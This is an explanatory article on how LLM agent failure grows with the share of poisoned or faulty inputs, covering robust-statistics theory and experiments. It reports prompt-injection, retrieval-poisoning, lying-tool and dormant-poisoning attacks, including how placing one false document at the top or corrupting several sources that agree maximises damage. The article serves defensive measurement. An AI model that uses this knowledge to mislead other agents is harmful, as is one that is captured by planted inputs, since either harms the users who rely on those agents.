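# How AI agent failure grows with the share of contaminated inputs

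## What a contamination dose-response curve measures

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of whatever causes it. Pharmacologists draw such curves for drugs, and toxicologists for poisons. For an AI agent, the dose is the share of inputs that are contaminated, meaning false, corrupted or planted, whether through an attack or an ordinary fault. The effect is failure at the task. People who run agents can't keep out every bad input, because web pages contain errors, tools break, and some people plant falsehoods on purpose. They therefore need to know how much worse the agent gets as the share of bad inputs grows, and whether it can take in some without harm.

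### Agents and the channels into them

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, picks an action such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and repeats until it answers or stops. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and changes things outside itself, through its tools or through messages to other agents. An agent may read dozens of inputs, compared with one for a chatbot answering a single question, and the agent's earlier choices determine which inputs it reads.

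Contamination can reach it through five channels:

- training data, the text from which the underlying model learned before anyone deployed it;
- retrieved documents, such as web pages or files that a search brings into the prompt;
- tool results, the outputs of other programs, for instance a malware scanner's label or a price from a database;
- stored memory, the notes that an agent keeps from earlier sessions and reads again later;
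- other agents, whose messages it may use as evidence or as instructions.

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups entry points more coarsely, into the agent's environment, memory and tools. Chu also covers training data and peer agents. The boundaries are a little artificial, since a search engine is also a tool, but the channels differ in ways that matter for the curve. Cleaning up the prompt doesn't correct something false that a model learned in training. A bad memory entry can sit unread for weeks and then take effect in a session with no other sign of trouble. According to Chu, most agents treat whatever their environment returns as trustworthy, although it is the source that deserves the least trust.

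### A share of what?

The horizontal axis is usually defined with too little care. *Dose* is the amount of contamination an experimenter or attacker adds, expressed as a count or a fraction. *Exposure* is the amount of contamination the agent reads. The *contamination fraction* (ε) is the contaminated share of a set of inputs, so its value is meaningful only if the set is specified.

The contamination fraction in an experiment depends on the denominator. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four invented miniature webs with 15,476 articles between them and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. That article is less than 0.01% of all the articles, about one in 3,900 of those in an average web, which is all the agent could search, and 10% of the list of ten search results. If the agent opens the top result and answers straight away, the false article is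 100% of what it read in full. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% in this experiment, which is a severe response to a tiny dose by the first measure and a fairly ordinary response to a large dose by the last.

A large dose can also produce almost no exposure. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, set traps made of fake academic papers whose references led in circles. GPT-4o entered the traps in 94.6% of runs and Llama-3-70B in only 5.6%. Llama's low rate reflects a lack of exposure rather than scepticism. It fetched a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues count such a model as untested, which is surely right.

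Sometimes the experimenter's program fails to deliver the intended dose. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) corrupted retrieved passages before a small Llama model read them. When the program tried to alter a number in all three passages, it succeeded in 6% of cases, because most passages contained no number it could change. If Fasolino had plotted failure against the number of passages the program was told to corrupt, the curve would have been too shallow, by an amount that varied with the type of edit.

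Security researchers often put the *attack success rate* on the vertical axis. This is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal comes about. The curve's natural starting point is *clean performance*, how well the agent does its task when all its inputs are sound. Leaving out clean performance can reverse a comparison between models. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, and then on the same tasks with one input altered. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 80.6 on the altered tasks, while Kimi-K3 scored 40.0 even on the clean ones. Kimi-K3 looks sturdier if only the relative drop is reported, because it lost 2.5% of its score and GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7%.

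The zero-contamination baseline can also be wrong. An earlier version of Fasolino's experiment used a rounding rule that could never return zero, so the published "clean" baseline contained one corrupted passage.

### Four shapes

Most of the relevant curves resemble one of four shapes, and each shape calls for a different decision about how much contamination is acceptable.

On a *proportional* curve, each additional unit of contamination does about the same damage. In *TodyComm* (2026), a group of six agents solved 90.7% of grade-school maths problems with no adversary among them, 70.9% with two, 62.4% with three and 50.0% with four, a loss of roughly ten percentage points per adversary. If halving the contamination halves the extra failures, an operator can compare the cost of a better filter with the cost of the failures it prevents, and stop improving the filter when the next improvement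 would cost more than it saves.

A *threshold* curve stays low and then climbs steeply across a narrow range of doses. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a defence that relies on a store of example prompts and responses, and tests what happens when the examples are bad. In text-only models and agents, the planted behaviour stayed relatively rare while only part of the store was bad, and became much more common once all of it was. Agents that also handle images were more sensitive to partial contamination. Below the threshold, extra cleaning barely reduces failures. Tests at low doses also reveal almost nothing about where the jump lies, so an agent with no failures at 5% contamination may still fail often at 20%. An operator therefore has to find the jump and keep contamination well below it. A related idea in statistics is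 the breakdown point, the smallest contaminated fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

*Early saturation* means that the first bad input causes most of the increase in errors. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues had agents judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages. Excluding abstentions, the agent gave a wrong verdict 7.9% of the time with clean passages, 40.2% with one poisoned passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The first bad passage added 32 points, and the step from three to five added two. Cutting contamination from half of the passages to a tenth still leaves the error rate at about five times the clean rate. The remaining options are to keep bad passages out altogether or to change how the agent weighs what it reads.

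Individual models in that experiment had quite different curves, differences that don't show in the average. Qwen2.5-72B was wrong 71.1% of the time with one poisoned passage and 76.2% with five. DeepSeek-V3's error rate rose almost evenly, from 34.7% to 50.7% to 66.2%. These models are from 2024. Five newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were wrong 42.5% of the time on average with five poisoned passages, but Zhan and colleagues tested them only at that dose, so the shape of their curves is unknown.

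Finally, some curves are nearly *flat*. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of GPT-2 on text containing random gibberish. When gibberish made up 20% of the data, the models' prediction error on clean text rose by only about 1%. A defence can also flatten a curve. In *To trust or not to trust* (2025), a four-agent system that filtered out untrustworthy messages kept the success rate of one attack below 25% even with three agents compromised. A flat curve justifies spending the cleaning budget elsewhere, provided that the agent actually processed the contamination and withstood it, unlike Llama-3, which left its citations unread. Proportional and flat curves both show what engineers call *graceful degradation*, in which failure grows in proportion to the dose or more slowly, without a sudden jump.

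Increasing contamination occasionally improves a system's performance. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) simulates a council of models in which an adversary corrupts a growing share of one member's contributions. With one way of combining the votes, accuracy dips and then recovers as the member becomes more reliably wrong. This happens because a system can learn to reverse the answers of a source that is always wrong, but can't get any useful information from one that is wrong about half the time.

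### Three ways to fail

Failure, treated so far as a single outcome, should be split into three. The agent may do what the attacker wants, it may give a wrong answer that nobody planned, or it may stop, abstain or hand the task to a human. This split partly follows an old distinction in computer security, which Chu applies to agents, between attacks on integrity (altering what the system does) and attacks on availability (keeping it from doing anything).

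One dose can move these in different directions. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave language models the reports of four intrusion detectors and asked them to classify network traffic. One, two or three of the detectors reported the same false label. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters responded as follows when the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout:

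| Corrupted detectors (of 4) | Correct | Gave the false label | Abstained or erred otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| 2 | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| 3 | 7% | 49% | 44% |

Corrupting one detector lowers accuracy by 28 points, mostly because the model abstains. A plot of only the false label would miss this and make one corrupted detector look harmless. Which column matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an intrusion classified as harmless needs to corrupt three detectors for even odds, but corrupting one already helps an attacker who wants to overload the human analysts, who receive every case on which the model abstains.

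Fasolino found a similar divergence. The share of answers that repeated a planted falsehood was 10.8% with one corrupted passage, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three, while abstentions kept rising, to 62.9%. Fasolino's explanation is that the model refuses instead of committing to an answer once the whole context is corrupt. This fits the results for edits that swapped one name for another, where repetition fell from 38% with two passages to 14% with three. But repetition rose from 32% to 100% when the edits altered numbers, though on only about nine runs. The categories also overlap, since more than half of the answers that repeated a falsehood also said that the information was insufficient.

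Researchers count abstentions differently, which makes their curves hard to compare. Zhan and colleagues drop abstentions from the count, while Zhang scores them as errors. If an agent became more cautious under contamination, the same behaviour would look better on one measure and worse on the other. None of the three categories captures the extra work that contamination can cause. In the hacking exercises of *AgentLSD* (2026), the model Gemma-4 31B still solved most of the challenges after the experimenters planted deceptions in them, but several of the deceptions sharply increased the number of steps and the amount of text it needed.

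### Random faults and chosen attacks

Contamination can be random, such as an outdated page, a garbled file or a drifting sensor, or it can be chosen by someone who decides which input to corrupt and what to put there. The two kinds can have very different dose-response curves, even when they look the same to the agent receiving them. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes both honest errors and deliberate manipulation as "Byzantine" behaviour, a term from distributed computing, because the other agents cannot tell them apart.

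The classic demonstration that targeted damage can do more harm than random damage comes from network science. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from simulated networks and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random left this average unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most connections doubled it. In a network whose nodes all had about the same number of connections, random and targeted removal had substantially the same effect. The curves for random and targeted damage therefore differ substantially only when some parts matter more than others.

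Some of an agent's inputs affect it far more than others. Shah and Ozgur put a lone false article first in every search, whereas a random draw of ten articles from one of their webs would include it about once in 390 searches. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, probably because the agent gets no error message. Content matters as well as position. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) replaced the same share of retrieved documents with different kinds of bad ones, and false documents harmed two small models more than irrelevant ones did. The flat curve for random gibberish in training data is therefore no evidence about documents written to teach the model something.

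A curve for random faults doesn't predict the effect of an attack, because it averages over many placements, most of them harmless, while an attacker looks for the worst one within reach. Attack experiments don't predict the effect of everyday faults either. They usually concentrate on one channel and one goal, while everyday faults turn up in places no attacker would bother with. In the software tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the most damaging change by a wide margin, averaged over five models, was leaving information out of the user's own request, which tests with planted web pages would not have revealed.

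## Contamination models and breakdown points in robust statistics

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which someone estimates a number from a set of readings and a share ε of the readings is wrong. The field that grew out of this work, robust statistics, gives exact results for how the error grows with ε. Some of these results apply to agents much better than others.

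### Two models of contamination

Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964, in a paper reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. The readings come from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution at all. It is as if nature tossed a biased coin for each reading, drawing from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and then hid the coin. Q could be harmless noise, a stuck sensor that always returns 1,000, or an attacker's best choice. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first general mathematical definition of a statistical model that is only approximately right.

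Huber's adversary must choose Q before seeing the honest readings, and can add bad readings but not remove good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger model, in which the adversary sees all n readings and can replace up to εn of them with anything. Removal matters most when a few readings carry all the information. In one of their examples, a single value, equal to the mean, has probability ε, and every other value has probability zero. With clean data, any value that appears twice is the mean. An adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the sample can delete those repeats, and the remaining data contain no information about the mean. For an agent, Huber's adversary resembles someone who plants extra pages on the web, while the stronger adversary resembles someone who can also push good pages out of the search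 results.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compared adversaries who see the sample before changing it with adversaries who can make the same kinds of change but must commit to them in advance. They showed that any method that withstands the second kind can be made to withstand the first by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it. In their theorem, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size. An agent that reads ten documents would need to collect at least on the order of 10,000, so the equivalence offers it little protection.

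### From the first bad reading to breakdown

Suppose there are 100 readings, where every good one is 10 and every bad one is 1,000. With five bad readings, the mean is 59.5 and the median is 10. The table also includes a 10% trimmed mean, which drops the ten lowest and ten highest readings and averages the rest.

| Bad readings (of 100) | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
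| 5 | 59.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 118.9 | 22.4 | 10 |
| 25 | 257.5 | 195.6 | 10 |
| 49 | 495.1 | 492.6 | 10 |
| 51 | 514.9 | 517.4 | 1,000 |

With the same data, the curve is proportional for the mean, flat and then steadily rising for the trimmed mean, and has a sharp threshold for the median. The mean also depends on how wrong the bad readings are. If the five bad readings had been a million each, the mean would have been 50,009.5 and the median still 10.

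The *breakdown point* reduces this to a single number. Suppose an adversary replaces k of n readings. The breakdown point is the smallest k/n that lets them push the estimate as far as they like. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel in 1968 and the usual finite-sample version to David Donoho and Huber in 1983. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one extreme enough reading suffices. For a trimmed mean it is essentially the share trimmed from each end (11 readings in the example, because ten get cut), and for the median it is about one half. Some writers use a different convention and count the largest share an estimate can withstand, so *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) gives the mean a breakdown point of 0.

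A breakdown point gives no information about the damage done before breakdown. Hampel's *influence function* covers the opposite end of the curve, the effect of the very first bit of contamination. If T(F) is the estimate that a method gives for data with distribution F, and Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at the value x, then

IF(x) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

The influence function is the rate at which an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data shifts to a value x. For the mean, it equals x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is about +1.25 or −1.25, depending only on which side of the median x lies. One percent of contamination therefore moves the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations, whether the bad values are slightly or extremely high.

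The *maximum-bias curve* joins the two ends. For each ε it gives the largest error that any choice of Q can cause when there is so much data that chance no longer matters, which makes it the statistical counterpart of a worst-case dose-response curve. For the mean, this error is infinite at every ε above zero. For the median of a standard normal, the worst Q puts all the bad readings on one side, for instance at infinity. The median is then the point b with half of all readings below it, and only honest readings are below it, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. Solving for b gives

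b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

| ε | Shift predicted from the initial slope | Actual worst-case shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | unlimited |

This curve rises slowly at first and then steeply. The first percentage point of contamination moves the median by 0.013 standard deviations, the forty-ninth moves it by 0.29, and the fiftieth can move it any distance. Hampel and colleagues give a rule of thumb for simple problems of this kind, on a textbook page that Loh reproduces. Extrapolating from the initial slope is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% and 25% contamination. At 49%, the straight line gives less than a third of the true shift.

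The median resists contamination, but on clean normal data it needs about 57% more readings than the mean to reach the same precision. Huber (1964) therefore proposed estimators between the two, which treat small deviations as the mean does and cap the influence of large ones. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) showed that estimators with this kind of cap still have a breakdown point of one half.

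### Why one half is the limit

When half of the data is consistently contaminated, no method can tell from the data alone which half is correct. Davies and Gather give the example of six readings: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three numbers with a constant λ added. If λ is 1,000, the true value could be near 1.5, with the three high readings made up by an adversary, or near 1,001.5, with the three low ones made up. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both, and in at least one of them that answer is off by about 500 or more. The adversary can make this error as large as they want by choosing a larger λ.

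The theorem applies to methods that are translation-equivariant, meaning that adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to the estimate. Methods that favour some answers in advance do not meet this condition and can exceed the limit. For example, someone who knows that the temperature lies between −50 and 60 degrees can confine the estimate to that range, and no amount of contamination will make the error infinite. Language models have a great deal of such knowledge from training. It helps against absurd claims, but much less against a false value that is as plausible as the true one.

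It also matters whether the bad readings agree with each other. In the example, the bad half forms a cluster exactly as orderly as the good half. When bad readings scatter, even a small minority of good ones may stand out. Davies and Gather mention signals that lie so close to a straight line that one might find them even when 99% of the data is noise. An agent may therefore cope with a majority of random faults and still fail when half of its sources repeat the same false claim.

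A related argument shows that some error remains even when the contaminated share ε is below one half. Two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε overlap so much that an adversary can add bad readings to each until the two mixtures are identical, and no amount of data can then distinguish them. In one dimension, Loh's notes prove that no translation-invariant method has a smaller worst-case bias than the median, so the median's shift of 0.14 at 10% contamination is the lowest worst-case bias any such method can achieve. An agent that reads more pages from the same contaminated pool reduces random error but not this bias.

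Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out what happens close to one half. If an adversary corrupts k of N readings, the sample is worth only about N − 2k clean readings, because each bad reading can cancel out a good one. A thousand readings with 400 corrupted are worth about 200, and with 490 corrupted about 20. For data with d coordinates, each with variance σ², the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

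σ²d / (N(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e / (1 − 2ε)).

More data can't remove the second term, which rises only slowly until ε is very near one half. The first term comes from having too few good readings left, and it matters more when N is small. An agent with 20 inputs, eight of them bad, already has the equivalent of only four. Large-sample curves like the one for the median therefore understate how badly moderate contamination affects an agent with few sources.

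When more than half the data is contaminated, Peng and Neykov point to list-decodable learning as the natural alternative. The method returns a short list of candidate answers that includes a good one, and choosing among them requires information from outside the data.

### Estimating many quantities at once

Most recent work concerns data with many coordinates, where the error is the distance between the estimated mean and the true one. How the smallest achievable error grows with the contaminated share ε depends on the assumptions made about the uncontaminated data. Ignoring constant factors, Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of ε for normal data, ε√log(1/ε) when the tails are no heavier than normal ones, and √ε when the variance is only assumed to be bounded. None of these errors grows with the number of coordinates.

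The √ε curve is steepest at the start, so going from no contamination to 1% adds as much error as going from 1% to 4%. This happens because the clean data may contain rare extreme values that contribute a lot to the mean, and no method can tell these from planted ones. Most of the error can therefore come from the first few bad inputs, even with the best possible method for combining inputs.

Simple methods do much worse in many dimensions. If you take the median of each coordinate, the error can reach ε√d, so with 10,000 coordinates and 1% contamination it can be of order 1 instead of 0.01. Removing the obvious outliers and then averaging doesn't solve the problem. Clean points typically lie about √d from the mean, here 100 standard deviations, so an adversary can place bad points at that same distance, all in one direction. No single bad point looks unusual, but together they move the average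 by one standard deviation.

The remedy, called filtering, relies on the fact that bad points must lie in a similar direction to shift the average much. If a fraction ε of the points moves the average by δ in some direction, those points add at least δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, they add about 100 to a variance that should be 1. The algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance, removes or downweights points that lie too far out along it, and repeats until no direction has excess variance. Some bad points survive, but their combined effect on the average is small.

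Computing time also limits robust estimation. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms that reach the optimal error, of order ε, in almost linear time under Huber's model. If the adversary can replace readings, the best possible error is of the same order, but evidence suggests that no fast algorithm can do better than the larger ε√log(1/ε). *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) describes a similar gap for data with limited moments, where a multivariate trimmed mean has the optimal error but no known fast algorithm. Methods also often need ε as an input, and people who run agents seldom know it. According to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), statisticians have studied error bars under contamination much less than the estimates themselves. Its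 example of intervals that work when ε is unknown, by Luo and Gao (2026), covers one dimension.

### What changes when an agent does the combining

This theory depends on a known rule for combining the readings, and a language model doesn't come with one. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) works out a very simple case, in which small models read examples of a linear relationship in the prompt and predict the next value. It proves that in a single-layer linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models, an attacker can force any prediction by replacing any one example. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, as for the mean, or 2.5% with 40 examples in the prompt. Larger models built like GPT-2 were also vulnerable, but attacks designed for the linear model didn't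 work on them, so they probably combine examples in some other way. Training on corrupted prompts made them considerably more robust, even against more corrupted examples than the training prompts contained. The failure curve of a real model therefore has to be measured, and further training can change it.

Agents also give some inputs more weight than others. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) cites the standard result that a weighted median stays bounded as long as the corrupted inputs hold less than half of the total weight. If an agent gives 60% of its weight to the top search result, a bad page in that position is enough to corrupt its answer, however many good pages are below it. This could plausibly explain GPT-5's collapse when a single false article ranked first in its search results.

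Inputs also differ in how often they fail, and they tend to fail together. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies Huber's model to panels of language models that grade answers. It replaces the panel's average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, which has a breakdown point of one half. The geometric median beat averaging by orders of magnitude when injected errors could be arbitrarily large, and by about 19% when the errors looked plausible on each criterion separately. Averaging was better when judges were only imprecise. Unreadable output, one natural kind of failure, affected 0.6% of gradings on one benchmark and up to 33% of the smallest judge's gradings on multilingual prompts in another. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) extends Huber's model to inputs that each have their own error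 rate. The judges' failures in *RoPoLL* were also correlated, at around 0.5. Correlation is harder to deal with than uneven error rates, because a panel with few bad judges on average can still have a bad majority on the hard cases.

An agent can make its bad inputs correlated, because what it reads first affects what it reads next. Suppose that 10% of pages are bad and an agent reads ten. If it picks them independently, at least half are bad in about 0.16% of runs. If it instead follows links from the first page, and bad pages link only to bad pages and good ones to good, all ten are bad in 10% of runs. The average share of bad pages is the same, but a median over the ten pages fails about sixty times as often. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) handles a related problem in learning from agents' logs by dividing the data into blocks and counting a whole block as corrupted. Its error bound grows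 by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of bad blocks. This protects against bad records that cluster, but scattered ones corrupt more blocks. With 1,000 records in 20 blocks, ten bad records in ten different blocks are only 1% of the records but corrupt half of the blocks, so the guarantee no longer holds.

An agent usually has to choose between discrete actions. A yes-or-no decision can't be arbitrarily far from the truth, so the breakdown point needs a new definition, for instance the smallest share of bad inputs that flips the decision. That share can be far below one half. Suppose an agent approves a payment if the median of its readings is below some limit. Bad readings shift the median gradually, but the decision flips as soon as the median crosses the limit. If the true value is half a standard deviation below the limit, the formula for the median implies that an adversary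 needs to control about 28% of the readings to flip the decision. If the true value is only a tenth of a standard deviation below the limit, 7% is enough.

When the top two models in a ranking are nearly tied, removing very few votes can change which comes first, because their scores hardly need to move. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by people's preferences. Removing two of the 57,477 votes, about 0.003%, changed the top-ranked model.

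If margins vary widely from task to task, the failure rate over the whole set will rise smoothly as contamination increases, even if each task has a sharp threshold. A proportional curve for a benchmark is therefore compatible with an agent that is either unaffected or completely wrong on each task.

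## How an agent's way of combining inputs shapes the curve

An *aggregation rule* is the way an agent combines many inputs into one answer or action. Each simple rule has its own dose-response curve, and comparing these curves with experimental results can suggest how a language model treats its evidence. This section covers four rules: one bad input is enough to cause failure, the majority decides, some inputs count for more than others, or the agent averages its inputs.

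### One bad input is enough

Suppose an agent reads n inputs. Each is contaminated with probability ε, independently of the rest. Each contaminated input has a probability q of capturing the agent, meaning that the agent accepts the falsehood or obeys the planted instruction and never recovers. A given input then does no harm with probability 1 − εq, and the agent succeeds only if all n inputs do no harm, so

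failure = 1 − (1 − εq)ⁿ.

This is the *any-hit* model. If the agent reads 50 inputs and has a 50% chance of believing each bad one (q = 0.5), the failure rate is about 22% at 1% contamination, 72% at 5% and 92% at 10%. The first percentage point of contamination adds about 22 points of failure, and the tenth adds about two. When failures are rare, the rate is roughly n × ε × q, so halving the contamination, the number of inputs, or the chance that the agent believes a bad one cuts the failure rate by about half.

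Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, measured something close to q for one kind of input. They replaced one tool result in each maths problem with a plausible wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then got 27.6% of the problems wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got 18.5% wrong, although both had solved every graded problem when the tools worked correctly. When the agents had to reconsider their solutions before submitting them, neither made an error. With only 28 of these trials for Haiku, its q could still be as high as 12%. For an agent that reads 50 such results, 1% of them false, the formula gives a failure rate of 13% at Haiku's original q and up to 6% when it has to reconsider. A tool that kept returning wrong results would probably be harder to catch, because in this experiment an agent that repeated the call got the true value.

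The clearest sign of the any-hit model is that one bad input is enough to cause nearly every failure. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted false passages in a collection searched by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which used the top five passages for each of 100 questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 outputs with one planted passage per question and in 96 with five. One planted passage was enough to reproduce the answer in 57 of those 60 outputs and in all 96. If q is 0.6, the formula predicts 99% with five passages, close to the 96% they found. But q depends on the scoring, since some outputs mentioned the attacker's answer only to question it. A second language model judged only 35 of the 60 to be clear endorsements.

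### The majority decides

Now suppose that an agent consults an odd number n of independent sources, each contaminated with probability ε, and adopts the most common answer. Clean sources all give the right answer and contaminated ones all give the same wrong answer. The agent fails when more than half of its sources are contaminated:

failure = Σ C(n, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

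where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of n.

| Contamination (ε) | 3 sources | 9 sources | 25 sources | 101 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.09% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 9.9% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 35.2% | 26.7% | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 90.1% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

Additional sources make the curve steeper but leave its midpoint at one half. They reduce failures when less than half of the inputs are contaminated and increase them when more than half are. The reduction follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the accuracy of the majority rises with their number and approaches 100%.

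Cleaning the inputs also reduces failures much more under majority voting than in the any-hit model. With nine sources, cutting contamination from 10% to 5% reduces majority-vote failures about 27-fold, because five sources must be wrong at once for the agent to fail. In the any-hit model, halving contamination at most halves the failures.

### Sources that fail together

These figures depend heavily on the sources being independent. Suppose that three of the nine sources reprint the same article, so that they are right or wrong together. At 10% contamination, the failure rate rises from 0.09% to 1.1%. If five of the nine reprint it, that article decides the vote and the failure rate is 10%, as if the agent had read only one source.

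More generally, let ρ be the average correlation between the correctness of any two of N voters, each right with probability p. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

By this measure, N correlated votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.3, nine votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that number above about 3.3.

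Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the failure rate that remains in an infinitely large committee. In the simplest version of their model, a member errs when a hidden score crosses a cutoff, and part of that score is common to all members. Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. If each member errs with probability ε, below one half, the majority errs with probability

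Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function used earlier for the median. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same floor for ensembles of language models. With ε at 10% and ρ at 0.6, it is 4.9%, more than fifty times the failure rate of just nine independent sources.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact verification and code review. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking one model three times and taking the majority gained almost nothing. These were ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who controls several sources can make those sources agree perfectly. In large groups of agents, each agent that adopts a claim may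 also become another source for it.

In the any-hit model, where a single bad input can capture the agent, correlation between bad inputs reduces the failure rate. With q now at 0.5, the earlier agent that reads ten inputs at 10% contamination fails in 40% of runs if the bad inputs are scattered, but in only 10% if they all arrive together in one run out of ten. An agent that takes a vote fails more often when the bad inputs are clustered.

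### Some inputs count for more

When inputs have unequal weights, failure depends on the *effective share*, the total weight on the contaminated inputs. In the earlier example, the top search result has 60% of the influence, and we assume the other nine split the rest evenly. One bad result in ten then has an effective share of 0.6 if it is at the top and about 0.04 if it is anywhere else. Because the top result alone decides a weighted vote, the curve for random contamination is a straight line, with failure equal to ε. If the top result had 40% of the influence, a bad top result would need at least two other bad results to win the vote, and failure at 10% random contamination would fall from 10% to about 2%.

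Shah and Ozgur only hypothesized that over-reliance on top results caused the collapse they saw when one false article ranked first. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the effect of position more directly. They gave ten models a search tool whose first page contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document, and then swapped the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. Putting the wrong-answer document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with clear results. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

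Part of this weight comes from which documents an agent opens. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs and never chose the wrong answer in those runs. It chose the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. Position therefore affected Opus 5 largely by changing which documents it opened. MiniMax M2.5, however, still chose the wrong answer in 66% of the runs in which it opened the right document.

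These agents could make only three tool calls. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested agents that run many searches and write long reports, and found that the rank of false documents in the search results had almost no effect. The agents adopted a planted false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents were at the front and in 64.5% when they were at the back. Position probably matters most when an agent reads little.

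Rank weights estimated from ordinary usage data are probably too large. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) lists position and relevance as the two most robust influences on which sources language models cite. But in *CITECHOICE* (2026), observed citation rates fell by 42.3 percentage points from the first result to the fifth, while moving a document above its competitor raised its citation rate by only 7.9 points and had no effect in a separate test. Search engines presumably put better documents first, so much of the observed gap would exist even if the agent ignored rank.

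### The agent takes an average

An agent that estimates a quantity might average the values it reads. If a share ε of them is false and all the false ones are equal, then

error = ε × (false value − true value).

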